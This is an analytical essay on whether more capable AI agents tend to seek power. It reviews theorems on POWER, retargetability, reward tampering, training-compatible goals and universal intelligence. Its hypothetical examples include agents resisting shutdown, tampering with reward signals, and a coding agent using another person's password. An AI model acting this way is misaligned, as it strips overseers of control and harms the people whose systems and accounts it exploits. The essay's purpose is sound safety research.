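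An agent that no longer receives rewards can't test the camera hypothesis. Cohen expects such an agent to hedge if it finds both hypotheses plausible. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and defend it, but it would also try to raise the number on the box. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so neither aim would overwhelm the other, and a very capable agent might nearly achieve both. The agent would still seek power, but it would also have a reason to make the world better. However, it could no longer learn more about its goal from new rewards.

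An agent that judges plans by its current reward function may lose very little performance in ordinary tasks. The agent in the grid still collects diamonds and wastes no time on tampering. But rewiring the reward cable can raise an agent's universal intelligence, so this agent loses points in every environment where tampering would increase its reward, even if it does the intended job better than AIXI would.

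### Empowerment and agents with other goals

In both Turner and colleagues' theorem and the reward-intervention argument, power is useful because it brings reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents also have a more direct drive towards power. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can influence what happens next. If a robot can reliably reach any one of four rooms, its empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no choices pick out one room in four. A robot locked in a single room has an empowerment of 0. Unlike POWER, this measure doesn't involve reward functions.

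Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their central equation, in simplified form, is:

variational empowerment = empowerment − D

D measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from the optimal policy. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks to zero. Variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and the paper concludes that a universal agent maximises empowerment.

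The equation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If D falls from 0.5 to 0, variational empowerment rises from 1.5 to 2 for the robot with four rooms and from −0.5 to 0 for the locked-up robot. Both values are then at their maximum, but neither robot can do anything it couldn't do before. In the limit, the agent's predictions of its own behaviour become accurate, but the agent doesn't necessarily move to places where it has more control.

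Hayashi and Takahashi also compare two regions that offer the same short-term reward but give the agent different amounts of control. An agent with a built-in bonus for empowerment would prefer the one with more control. AIXI has no such bonus and values power only as a means to reward, so it would prefer that region only if it expected more reward there in the long run.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from Cohen's argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have almost no effect on the utility.

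Without that condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always earns a little more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter also examine what happens when the interaction might end. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1 and a risky action earns 2, but each risky action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action, which keeps the agent alive, is worth 1 in total, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. The advantage of staying alive depends on the rewards being positive. If every reward were negative and ending the interaction counted as 0, the agent would do best to end it at once, a result Hutter and others had studied earlier.

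A more general utility function doesn't by itself prevent reward intervention. If utility depends on the numbers the camera has shown, the agent can still intervene by holding up a sheet of paper. But a history also includes the agent's own actions, so the utility function could penalise holding up the paper. Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward function based on the full history can avoid input tampering whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because it can give reward only for following that policy. But they point out that designers who could write such a function would usually find it easier to program the policy directly.

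## Where the assumptions fail for trained systems

Premise 2 is that trained AI systems resemble ideal agents closely enough for the mathematical results to apply to them. They do not seem to at first. Developers train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make some of its behaviour more common and some less. The model never computes an optimal policy, and its goals are not drawn at random from an orbit. Several researchers have therefore tried to rebuild the argument on assumptions that trained systems might meet.

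### Agents that don't find the best plan

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power doesn't require an optimal agent. It is enough that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice, a property the paper calls retargetability.

In the simplest version of the hallway, the robot ends up in the kitchen, in the workshop or off. Let A contain only the off state and B the two rooms. Write θ for the setting, and f(A | θ) and f(B | θ) for the probabilities that the robot ends up in A or B. The way the robot makes decisions is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of shuffling θ that meet these conditions:

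- If a setting favours A, meaning that f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), each of the n shuffles turns it into a setting that favours B.
- The shuffled settings all belong to the set of settings under consideration.
- Two different shuffles never produce the same setting.

The theorem says that in every orbit:

number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

The proof extends the earlier pairing argument. Each setting that favours A now has n partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner. If the off state has the highest reward, we can swap that reward with the kitchen's or the workshop's, so n is 2. With twenty rooms, n would be 20. More ways of swapping states therefore do guarantee a stronger tendency, which answers a question from the 2021 paper.

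Turner and Tadepalli work through several decision rules for a Pac-Man player who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The same figures apply to the robot if the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six settings.

| How the robot decides | Settings that favour a room | Settings that favour off | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most valuable outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the least valuable outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
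| Usually takes the more valuable outcome, but sometimes errs | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Even a robot that tries to get as little reward as possible tends to stay on. So does one that ignores the rewards and picks a destination at random, because two of its three possible destinations are rooms. Both still need some competence. The random robot has to go to the destination it picks, which Turner and Tadepalli contrast with turning a steering wheel at random.

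Quantilisation, one of the milder rules from the previous section, also meets the condition if the agent draws from all outcomes with equal probability. The proof doesn't cover a quantiliser that draws from what a person might do, because people aren't equally likely to choose every outcome. A robot that always presses the switch, whatever the setting, isn't retargetable.

### Montezuma's Revenge

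Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, collecting keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which long made the game very hard for AI systems.

Suppose the player in a game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that attaches a separate reward to each move will climb down under only one in five arrangements of those rewards, so it usually dies. An agent that chooses by where it will end up usually climbs down, because almost everything else in the game requires being alive. Both agents are retargetable, the first over actions and the second over outcomes, but only retargetability over outcomes produces the tendency to survive. To apply the theorem to a language model, we would need to know which agent it behaves more like.

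Next, suppose the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because a player who has left can have visited more places and picked up more items. For an agent that plans perfectly, n is the number of outside screens divided by the number of inside screens, rounded down. If there were 1,000 times as many screens outside as inside, at least 1,000 settings would favour leaving for each one that favoured staying.

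Nobody trains agents by searching through every possible game, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider learning algorithms that get a fixed reward for each type of item. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are, so it isn't retargetable in this way. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it trains a player that stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would make the player leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, which records the places it has reached and explores onwards from them, is probably even more retargetable.

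They prove that the condition holds for one simple learner, which tries the available first moves and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. Their case for the more capable algorithms is less formal. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since a method is useful partly because developers can apply it to many different tasks.

Language-model training is clearly retargetable in an everyday sense, since developers can get different models by rewarding polite answers or rude ones. But the theorem still counts every setting in an orbit equally, so Thorstad's complaint about shuffled values still applies. The problem lies in the requirement that shuffled settings stay within the set under consideration. Suppose we consider only the reward functions that a careful developer might use, and all of them reward the system for accepting shutdown.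 Shuffling any of them could produce one that the developer would never use, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

Retargetability also works in both directions. If changing the reward can make a system that accepts shutdown resist it, changing the reward back may well make the system accept shutdown again. So the result removes the assumption of optimality from premise 2 but keeps the assumption about where goals come from.

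### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner had a deeper doubt about the original theorem, which he set out in a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". In many common training methods, the reward for an action a in state s changes the system like this:

change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the system. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more common if it earns more than the baseline and rarer if it earns less.

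This formula doesn't require the system to want R, or even to represent it. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that reward changes the network and how it generalises, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in situations unlike its training.

Suppose three robots have learned to sweep a floor. The first robot's goal is a clean floor, the second's is a high number on its reward counter, and the third has only learned to move its brush whenever it sees dust. All three sweep equally well and earn the same rewards in training, so the formula reinforces sweeping in each. Only the second robot would rewire the counter if it got the chance.

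Training also reinforces only what a system does. A robot that never touches the counter's wires gets no reward for touching them. If it brushes against them by accident and the counter jumps, the next update makes touching them more likely. Whether a system learns to tamper can therefore depend on what it happens to try early on. AIXI, by contrast, considers every computable environment from the start, so it doesn't need to discover tampering by accident.

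Turner later judged that reasoning from optimal policies had been misguided, and this criticism applies to his own best-known theorem. It applies less to the later work on retargetability, which only requires the reward function to influence what the trained system does. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change their priorities even if they never thought about it. They label this part of their argument speculation.

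Cohen replies that a system can't be good at everything without pursuing reward. An agent that repeated its old habits would do badly at the unfamiliar games in his example. On this view, the dust-triggered robot is possible only because sweeping is a narrow job.

The reply is convincing for universal intelligence, where the agent sees its reward at each step, but less so for a typical language model. During reinforcement learning, the model gets its task in words and finishes its answer, and the training program then uses the reward to adjust the weights. The model may never see the reward. A skilled model that reads instructions carefully could do very well on most benchmarks without treating reward as evidence of what it should do. The difference is smaller for an agent that tests its own code and tries again after each failure, because the test results work much like a visible score.

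Using reward as evidence is also different from wanting it. People can learn a new video game by watching the score, and most stop caring about the score when they stop playing. Cohen would answer that a sufficiently general agent will notice that the same strategy also works outside the game. It seems right that the agent could work this out, but whether it would act on the discovery depends on its propensities.

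Researchers can test whether a model pursues reward or has simply learned to do what users ask by studying cases where the two call for different behavior. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers long answers, while the user has asked for a short one. Only a reward-pursuing model should then write more. A single result of this kind would be ambiguous, because the model might take the grader's preference as a better guide to what people want. Researchers would need to vary which preference belongs to the grader and which to the user, and to compare versions from early and late in training. If training on rewards makes models pursue reward, the later versions should follow the grader's preference more often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies such a test to four stages of one OpenAI training run, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward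 seeker?*, found no such effect in an open model.

### Goals that fit the training

A system that doesn't adopt reward as its goal might still adopt some other goal that explains its behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what the power-seeking theorems imply about such goals. They count only the reward functions in an orbit that are compatible with training, rather than all of them.

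They call a goal training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent takes the best action according to that goal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did there. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

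Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with equal probability. They then put the agent in a new state from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training. The agent can shut down, which earns the off state's reward once, or do something else. All rewards are zero or positive.

Suppose one of the other options is to go to a charging dock and stay there. Let V be the number of future steps the agent can spend at the dock, with later steps discounted. If the agent strictly prefers to shut down, then:

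r(off) > V × r(dock)

If V is greater than 1, the off state must have a higher reward than the dock. Swapping the two rewards makes the dock worth V times the off state's original reward. That is more than shutting down can earn, so the agent goes to the dock. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training as well as the original.

Each place like the dock supplies one such swap. With n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one side lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That share is at least 90% with nine places and at least 99% with 99.

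How many places count depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount rate of 0.9, V is 10 for a dock the agent reaches on its next step, about 3.9 for one it reaches in ten steps, and only 0.47 for one it reaches in thirty, which is too low to guarantee that the swap works. Raising the discount rate to 0.99 increases V for the dock thirty steps away to about 75.

In the paper's title, "probable" means that power-seeking incentives are likely to arise in trained agents, and "predictive" means that we can use those incentives to foresee bad behaviour in new situations. The result at least partly meets Thorstad's demand for an account of training. It also explains why good behaviour in training isn't enough, since many goals can produce the same behaviour.

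But the figure of n/(n + 1) doesn't depend on what happened in training. Suppose developers train a robot to shut down on request in a thousand different rooms, and it always does. In a new room, the theorem gives the same figure as it would if the robot had never seen an off switch, because the rewards there can take any values, regardless of what the robot learned in the other rooms.

Trained systems respond to features that situations share, which is how a language model can answer a question that nobody has asked before. If a goal assigns value to features rather than to individual states, training can also constrain that goal in situations that weren't in the training data.

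Suppose a robot's goal gives it 1 point for each gram of dust it collects and w points for shutting down when someone asks. We don't know w, but in training the robot once shut down with 5 grams still on the floor, so w must be at least 5. If someone asks it to shut down in a new room with 3 grams left, it will do so for every value of w that fits its training behavior, so drawing one of those values at random can't change the result. In a room with 50 grams left, it might not shut down, depending on w.

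On this simple picture, a model trained to accept shutdown will keep accepting it in new situations where resisting offers no more than it did in training, but may not where resisting offers more. That matters for AI agents, because a model might learn to accept shutdown in short conversations, where resisting would gain it little, and then work for weeks on a project with access to a company's servers. Training on situations where resisting offers more would extend the range in which we could rely on the model's behaviour, as long as it treated them as the same kind of situation.

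Krakovna and Kramar list the main simplifications and hope that later work will relax them. The result depends heavily on the requirement that rewards aren't negative. If the dock were worth −1 at every step and the off state −1 once, an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 would lose 10 by staying at the dock and only 1 by shutting down. The proof also assumes that the new situation is cut off from the training states, which fits CoinRun better than it fits a language model that encounters familiar words and tools everywhere.

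The weakest assumption may be that the system learns a goal at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI as having motivations, but uses the word so broadly that "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" counts as one. A system made up of thousands of such motivations could do impressive work without having anything like a single reward function over future states. It might still have some harmful tendencies, but we couldn't identify them by counting compatible goals.

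### What training selects

Another approach is to study directly which behaviours become more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition. A trait here is any measurable tendency, such as flattering the user or thinking about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against real training runs.

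*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, does something similar with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In the simplest case, where each attempt at a task either shows the trait or doesn't, the equation is:

change in q = q × (1 − q) × (w₁ − w₀) / w

Here q is the share of attempts that show the trait. Each round of training multiplies that share by w₁/w and the share without the trait by w₀/w, where w is the average of w₁ and w₀ weighted by the two shares. Suppose 10% of attempts show the trait, w₁ is 1.2 and w₀ is 1. Then w is 1.02, and one round of training raises the trait's share to about 11.8%.

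A trait can spread without causing the higher reward. In one of the paper's experiments, a hidden quality of each action determined its reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread even though the reward function didn't include it. When the trait was correlated with low quality instead, it became rarer. If no action displayed the trait, q was 0, so its share couldn't change, as the equation implies. This fits Turner's point that training can't reinforce what a system never tries.

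Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. To see why, suppose a model can succeed at a task either by using a skill specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. At the start, the specific skill is a hundred times as common as the other approach. Each round of practice doubles the odds of a successful approach relative to a failing one, and there is enough computing for twenty rounds.

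If all twenty rounds use the same task, both approaches grow equally fast, and the specific skill stays a hundred times as common. If half the rounds use a second task that needs a different skill, each skill doubles only ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards helps with both tasks, so it doubles all twenty times, growing by a factor of about a million, and ends up about ten times as common as either skill. With the rounds split evenly among four tasks, it ends up more than 300 times as common as any one skill.

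*Physics of RL*, an online post with a more careful toy model, reaches a similar result. In this model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. The result depends on how easily a strategy carries over. Reward-seeking would lose its advantage if the system being trained had to learn afresh how to read each grader.

A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The same is true of careful reasoning and following instructions. Varied training environments may therefore favour the general skills that developers want. Whether they favour reward-seeking over honest effort depends on the cases where the two earn different rewards, which are mainly cases where the grader makes mistakes.

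Suppose a model that follows instructions earns full reward on 99% of tasks and none on the 1% where the grader is wrong, while a reward-seeking model earns full reward on all of them. If training multiplies each tendency in proportion to its average reward, and reward-seeking starts out a hundredth as common as instruction-following, the two become equally common after about 460 rounds. If developers reduce the grader's error rate to 0.1%, this takes about 4,600 rounds. The general argument that training favors reward-seeking is the same in both cases, but a shorter training run might end long before reward-seeking mattered.

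Training could also produce harmful motivations other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that would do as well in training as reward-seeking, such as wanting whatever makes the system's own behaviour more common after the next update. The post doesn't present any of them as certain to arise. Developers can also help good motivations do equally well, for instance by telling a model during training that it is allowed to exploit a flaw in the grader, so that a model that wants to follow instructions gets just as much reward.

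A trained model's motives also depend on its starting point. *The behavioral selection model* combines the pressure from training with a prior, the probability of each pattern of thought before selection begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how early advantages can grow, so that the tendencies a model brings from its earlier training affect what reinforcement learning strengthens. Two developers could therefore use the same tasks and graders and still get models with different motives.

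### A better footing for premise 2

The argument from selection supports premise 2 better than the theorems do. It doesn't require an optimal agent, a uniform draw from an orbit or even a coherent goal. It concerns quantities that researchers can measure during training, such as how often a trait appears and how much more reward it earns. It can also apply to everyday choices that instrumental convergence doesn't cover. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help us predict what they will do.

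However, this reasoning supports a different conclusion from premise 1. Training selects a strategy because it earned reward in the environments developers used, not because it would keep the most options open in the wider world. If no training task lets a model gain reward by avoiding shutdown, training creates no direct pressure to avoid it. A reward-seeking model might generalise from other tasks and resist shutdown anyway, but that is a further claim about generalisation. A model that seeks only a high score on its current task also has much less use for lasting control than Cohen's agent, which plans for the long term.

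Ordinary training can still create pressure to seek power. Suppose a coding agent sometimes lacks permission to open a file it needs. It can stop and ask, or look for someone else's password. If the grader checks only whether the finished code works, agents that take the password will complete more tasks, and the habit will spread. If the grader gives nothing for work done with a stolen password and full marks for asking, the habit will die out. Only the grading differs between the two cases, since the goals in the agent's orbit and the number of options the password opens up are the same.

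## Whether a higher score means a stronger tendency to seek power

Two equally skilled coding agents can differ in whether they take someone else's password, because their developers graded them differently. Premise 3 requires that, despite such differences, systems with higher scores generally have a stronger tendency to seek power. But the theorems and the general score use different averages, and neither average measures a system's tendency to seek power.

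### Two averages

POWER averages over reward functions, and it describes one state in one environment. Universal intelligence averages over environments, and it describes one policy.

| | POWER | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | An environment and a state in it | A policy |
| What varies | The reward function | The environment, which includes its own rewards |
| Who acts | A perfect player for each reward function | The agent itself |
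| What raises it | Moving to a state with better options | Choosing better |

If someone carries the patient robot from the left-hand desk to the right-hand one, its POWER rises from 0.58 to 0.67, but its universal intelligence stays the same because its policy hasn't changed. If the robot instead stays put and gets a new program that plans routes, replacing one that kept walking into walls, its universal intelligence rises but its POWER stays the same, because POWER is calculated as if the robot always acted optimally.

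An agent can have the highest possible POWER score without any tendency to seek power. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is at its maximum in a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and then stay in it. With eight states and independent random rewards between 0 and 1, that maximum is 8/9. A robot in such a state would have a POWER of 8/9 even if its program never moved it and it had almost no intelligence.

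An online exchange, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, concerns the same distinction. The original poster objects that, by Legg and Hutter's informal definition, a billion dollars would make someone more intelligent. A commenter replies that the money is a fact about the world, and that reasoning is the only thing an agent brings to every environment.

The boundary is less clear for other advantages. The original poster points out that knowing when US presidents were born and died counts as part of intelligence, though it helps in fewer situations than a billion dollars would. The commenter answers that an algorithm can't be physically strong but could perhaps be charismatic, if it has social skills built in or learns them easily. An AI model's persuasiveness is therefore part of its policy and affects its score, while its access to a bank account is part of the environment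 and doesn't. A persuasive model might well get someone to give it access to a bank account, which would raise its POWER. Premise 3 concerns whether it would try.

### Power for an agent that is still learning

The nearest thing to a bridge between the two averages is in an appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper. It replaces the perfect player with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and returns, roughly, the best policy the agent knows for it. The resulting quantity, suboptimal POWER, is:

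POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V_pol(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches on its next step from s, and V_pol is its expected total reward from s′ if it follows the policy pol returns. E averages over both reward functions and chance. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

In a version of the paper's example with doors and buttons added, an agent can go through a left-hand or a right-hand door. Behind the left-hand door, half the buttons lead to room 1 and half to room 2. Behind the right-hand door, one button leads to room 3, one leads to room 4, and an extremely large number of others lead to room 5. The agent stays forever in whichever room it reaches. It can experiment in a simulator, but it will almost certainly never find the buttons for rooms 3 and 4 by trial and error.

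Turner and colleagues describe the agent's power at the start for three levels of knowledge. The figures below assume a patient agent and independent random rewards between 0 and 1. The last three columns follow from the same set-up but aren't in the paper.

| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power after going left | Power after going right | Chance that it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
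| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two rare buttons | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The agent's power at the start grows as it learns, even though its position hasn't changed. In that respect, suboptimal POWER behaves like a capability score. Also averaging it over many environments would give something close to universal intelligence, except that the agent would know its goal in advance instead of having to work it out from rewards.

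The fully informed agent is more capable, but it is slightly less inclined to take the door that gives it more power. It has more power if it goes right, and it goes right three times out of five. The partly informed agent has more power if it goes left, and it goes left two times out of three.

Learning can also strengthen the tendency, and perhaps it usually does. A patient robot that knows of two rooms presses the off switch in one third of the possible arrangements of rewards. Once it has discovered twenty rooms, it does so in only one of every 21. This is probably the strongest support the theorems can give premise 3, because more capable agents know about more things they could do, and an agent can do most of them only while it is switched on. But the figures depend on shuffling rewards among states, so they apply to a real robot only if its goals come from something like that shuffle.

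### At the maximum score

If an agent has the maximum score, we can tell what it will do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) equates having the maximum score with being Bayes optimal. Like AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

An agent with the maximum score resists shutdown in every situation it could meet where resisting brings more expected reward. If it let people switch it off in one of those situations, changing that choice would raise its score, which is impossible. This argument doesn't require counting reward functions. It also shows that the agent accepts shutdown wherever accepting brings more expected reward.

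Even here, as in Wyeth and Hutter's examples, staying alive is best only if the rewards are positive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a reward maximiser treats death like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, so shifting the rewards from positive to negative can make it seek death instead of avoiding it.

Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.6 at each of its next ten steps, for a total of 6, and would get 0 if it were off. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying on worth −4, so the robot does best to switch itself off. In most models of reward learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. It does here because the reward for being off stays at 0. Legg and Hutter's most intelligent agent tends to preserve itself partly because they chose a scale on which rewards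 lie between 0 and 1.

Martin and colleagues also found that as AIXI survives longer, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course falls towards zero, whatever the true chance, though it can still believe that another course would kill it. An agent with the maximum score might therefore take few precautions against an off switch that nobody has ever pressed.

Hayashi and Takahashi come closest to arguing that power-seeking also grows as an agent's score rises toward the maximum. But the growth in variational empowerment that they describe can come entirely from better self-prediction, as it did for the robot locked in a single room. The paper also relies on a proof that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's as its experience grows without limit. But an agent can come very close to AIXI in expected reward and still behave quite differently in situations that contribute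 little to that average.

### Just below the maximum

The argument below shows how differently two agents with nearly the same score can behave at an off switch. It follows from Legg and Hutter's formula, but it isn't in their paper.

Call one agent the resister and the other the yielder. The resister does whatever it can to stop people from switching it off, and the yielder always lets them. In every other situation, the two act identically. Their scores can then differ only through environments where an agent might meet an off switch, or something it would mistake for one. Let w be the total weight of those environments. The total reward in any environment lies between 0 and 1, so the two agents' results there can't differ by more than 1. Therefore:

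|Υ(resister) − Υ(yielder)| ≤ w

A program for such an environment has to describe a machine, a switch that controls it, and someone who might press the switch. Suppose every such program uses the same first 30 bits to do this. In Legg and Hutter's system, all the programs that share their first 30 bits have a combined weight of at most 2^(−30), so w is at most about one in a billion. Thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text, so a realistic description would surely need more, which would make w even smaller.

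A small gain elsewhere can outweigh a difference of one in a billion. Suppose the yielder earns an extra 0.01 in one simple game with a complexity of 8 bits. The game has a weight of 1/256, so the yielder's score rises by about 0.00004, some 40,000 times the most it could lose by accepting shutdown. The yielder now has the higher score but the weaker tendency to seek power, contrary to premise 3.

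A policy can also score within a billionth of the maximum and accept shutdown every time, because changing only what AIXI does at off switches lowers its score by at most w. To rule out such a policy, we would have to know both its score and the maximum to at least nine decimal places, and no computer can calculate either.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related criticism that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score under the formula depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer. Few environments that contain people, computers and switches are likely to be that simple.

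The yielder can avoid every abstract trap as skilfully as the resister does. An off switch, described abstractly, is a trap of this kind, an action or event after which the agent gets no more reward. A very short program can describe that, so such traps may well carry a lot of weight, and an agent that kept falling into them would lose points. But the yielder only has to behave differently from the resister when a person wants to switch it off, and w covers only the environments where the two agents might behave differently.

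The size of w also depends on the reference machine. Someone could use Leike and Hutter's method to build a machine whose shortest programs all describe environments with off switches. On that machine, w would be large, and we might learn a good deal from a high score about how an agent responds to shutdown, because the designer would have turned a general score into a test of that response.

Practical scores have the same gap. If no benchmark in an index involves an off switch, w is 0, and a model that resists shutdown can get the same score as one that allows it. The argument also applies to reward intervention if w is instead the weight of the environments in which an agent could tamper with its reward.

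A defender of premise 3 could reply that the bound shows only that a policy like the yielder exists, not that anyone can train one. An agent that has learned to keep its options open in thousands of other situations may treat an off switch as one more obstacle, and developers may find it hard to teach a lasting exception. This reply is reasonable and may be correct, but it is a claim about how trained habits carry over to new situations. The evidence for it has to come from tests of trained models, not from the power-seeking theorems or the definition of universal intelligence.

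### What a high score does show

A high score is still evidence that an agent can gain and keep options when that increases its reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. Over the first two turns, resting earns about 0.05 and climbing earns 0.25. An agent that looks only one step ahead always rests, except for occasional random moves, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter expect the second agent to have a higher universal intelligence in general, because many environments reward the same foresight.

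Acquiring money, allies or computing power also requires giving up something now for a better position later. This skill matters in so many environments that an agent can hardly reach a very high score without it. That claim doesn't depend on what most goals favour, because each environment has its own rewards, so Thorstad's objections about shuffled values don't apply.

An average score guarantees more about a model's skill at gathering and protecting resources when more of the tests require that skill. Suppose a model averages 95% on twenty equally weighted tests, four of which can't be passed without it. Even if the model had perfect scores on the other sixteen, it must have averaged at least 75% on those four. If only one of the twenty tests required the skill, the model could have scored zero on that test and still averaged 95%.

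So a score can set a lower bound on an agent's abilities but, as the example of the specialist in the virus laboratory showed, it doesn't set the upper bound that the weakest version of the argument's conclusion needs.

### Generality, capability and control

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) argue in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* that a single level of intelligence combines several factors that affect risk in different ways. They order tasks by difficulty and plot an agent's success rate at each level. The agent's capability is the area under the curve, and its generality is how steeply the curve falls.

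Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first is more general in this sense, because it doesn't fail unexpectedly on easy tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that generality makes an agent more predictable, which is reassuring in an automated assistant, for example. But they also expect risk to rise with generality, since it takes longer to show that a system is safe when it can do more things.

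Their generality differs from the breadth that matters in Cohen's argument about reward. An agent that solved every easy chess problem and failed every hard one would have a steeply falling curve, even if it had never encountered anything but chess. A score for this kind of generality could therefore rise without the agent becoming any more likely to reason about where its reward comes from.

The third quantity, control, is how reliably an agent does what it sets out to do. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure it by how predictable the agent's path is in tasks where it usually succeeds. In their example, an agent has a limited number of steps to cross a grid to a goal, and some squares are pits it can't escape. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit. They claim that more control leads to less risk, because an agent that wanders less is less likely to fall in.

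The claim is weaker than it looks because control counts only the grids on which the agent succeeds at least, say, 95% of the time. An agent in a pit can't reach the goal, so on those grids the risk of falling into one is already 5% or less, and more control can't reduce it by more than that. On the grids that control doesn't count, an agent might walk into the same pit every time.

The pits in this example resemble the off state in the hallway, since an agent that enters one loses all its options. But here the developers want the agent to stay out of the pits, so the action that keeps its options open is also the safe one. When a person is trying to switch off a misbehaving robot, the robot keeps its options open by avoiding shutdown, which is unsafe. Skill at avoiding states like these can therefore lower one risk and raise another.

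Burden and Hernández-Orallo recognise this second kind of risk. They warn that a system may exert too much control over its environment and leave other agents with less freedom. They also think that a capable and general system might be better at finding weaknesses in its environment and using them to gain control. They conclude that capability, generality and control influence one another to an extent that nobody yet knows, which is less definite than premise 3 requires.

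### Agents whose goals we don't know

Legg and Hutter remark that an agent that acts at random has the lowest intelligence, at least among agents "that are not actively trying to perform badly". An agent that works out which lever gives the reward and then pulls the other one needs as much skill as the learner in the two-lever games, but it scores lower than one that pulls levers at random. The score measures how well an agent pursues reward, so it can badly underrate the skill of an agent that is pursuing something else.

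In *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, Jessica Taylor proposes a rough definition: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any end. Taylor points out that it would be silly to call a paperclip-making machine stupid because it makes so few staples. We might not know what an agent wants, but a capable paperclip maker and a capable staple maker would both learn to harness energy.

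If we used this as our general score, premise 3 would be true almost by definition, since a higher score would be a stronger tendency to acquire things like energy and resources. But then we couldn't use the premise to learn anything new about a system, because evaluators would have to find out how much power the system tends to acquire before they could score it.

On this measure, an agent's intelligence also depends on what it wants. Taylor notes that very impatient agents would score badly because they neglect to build up resources, and that an agent whose goal was to die as quickly as possible would score very badly. Such an agent might still be very good at achieving its goal. A commenter on the post objects that the usefulness of means such as resources should be a theorem about intelligent agents, not the definition of intelligence, because these means matter only in games that continue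 after the agent's first move. Taylor replies that games that continue are generally more important, and that an AI inventing new technology would probably need many turns.

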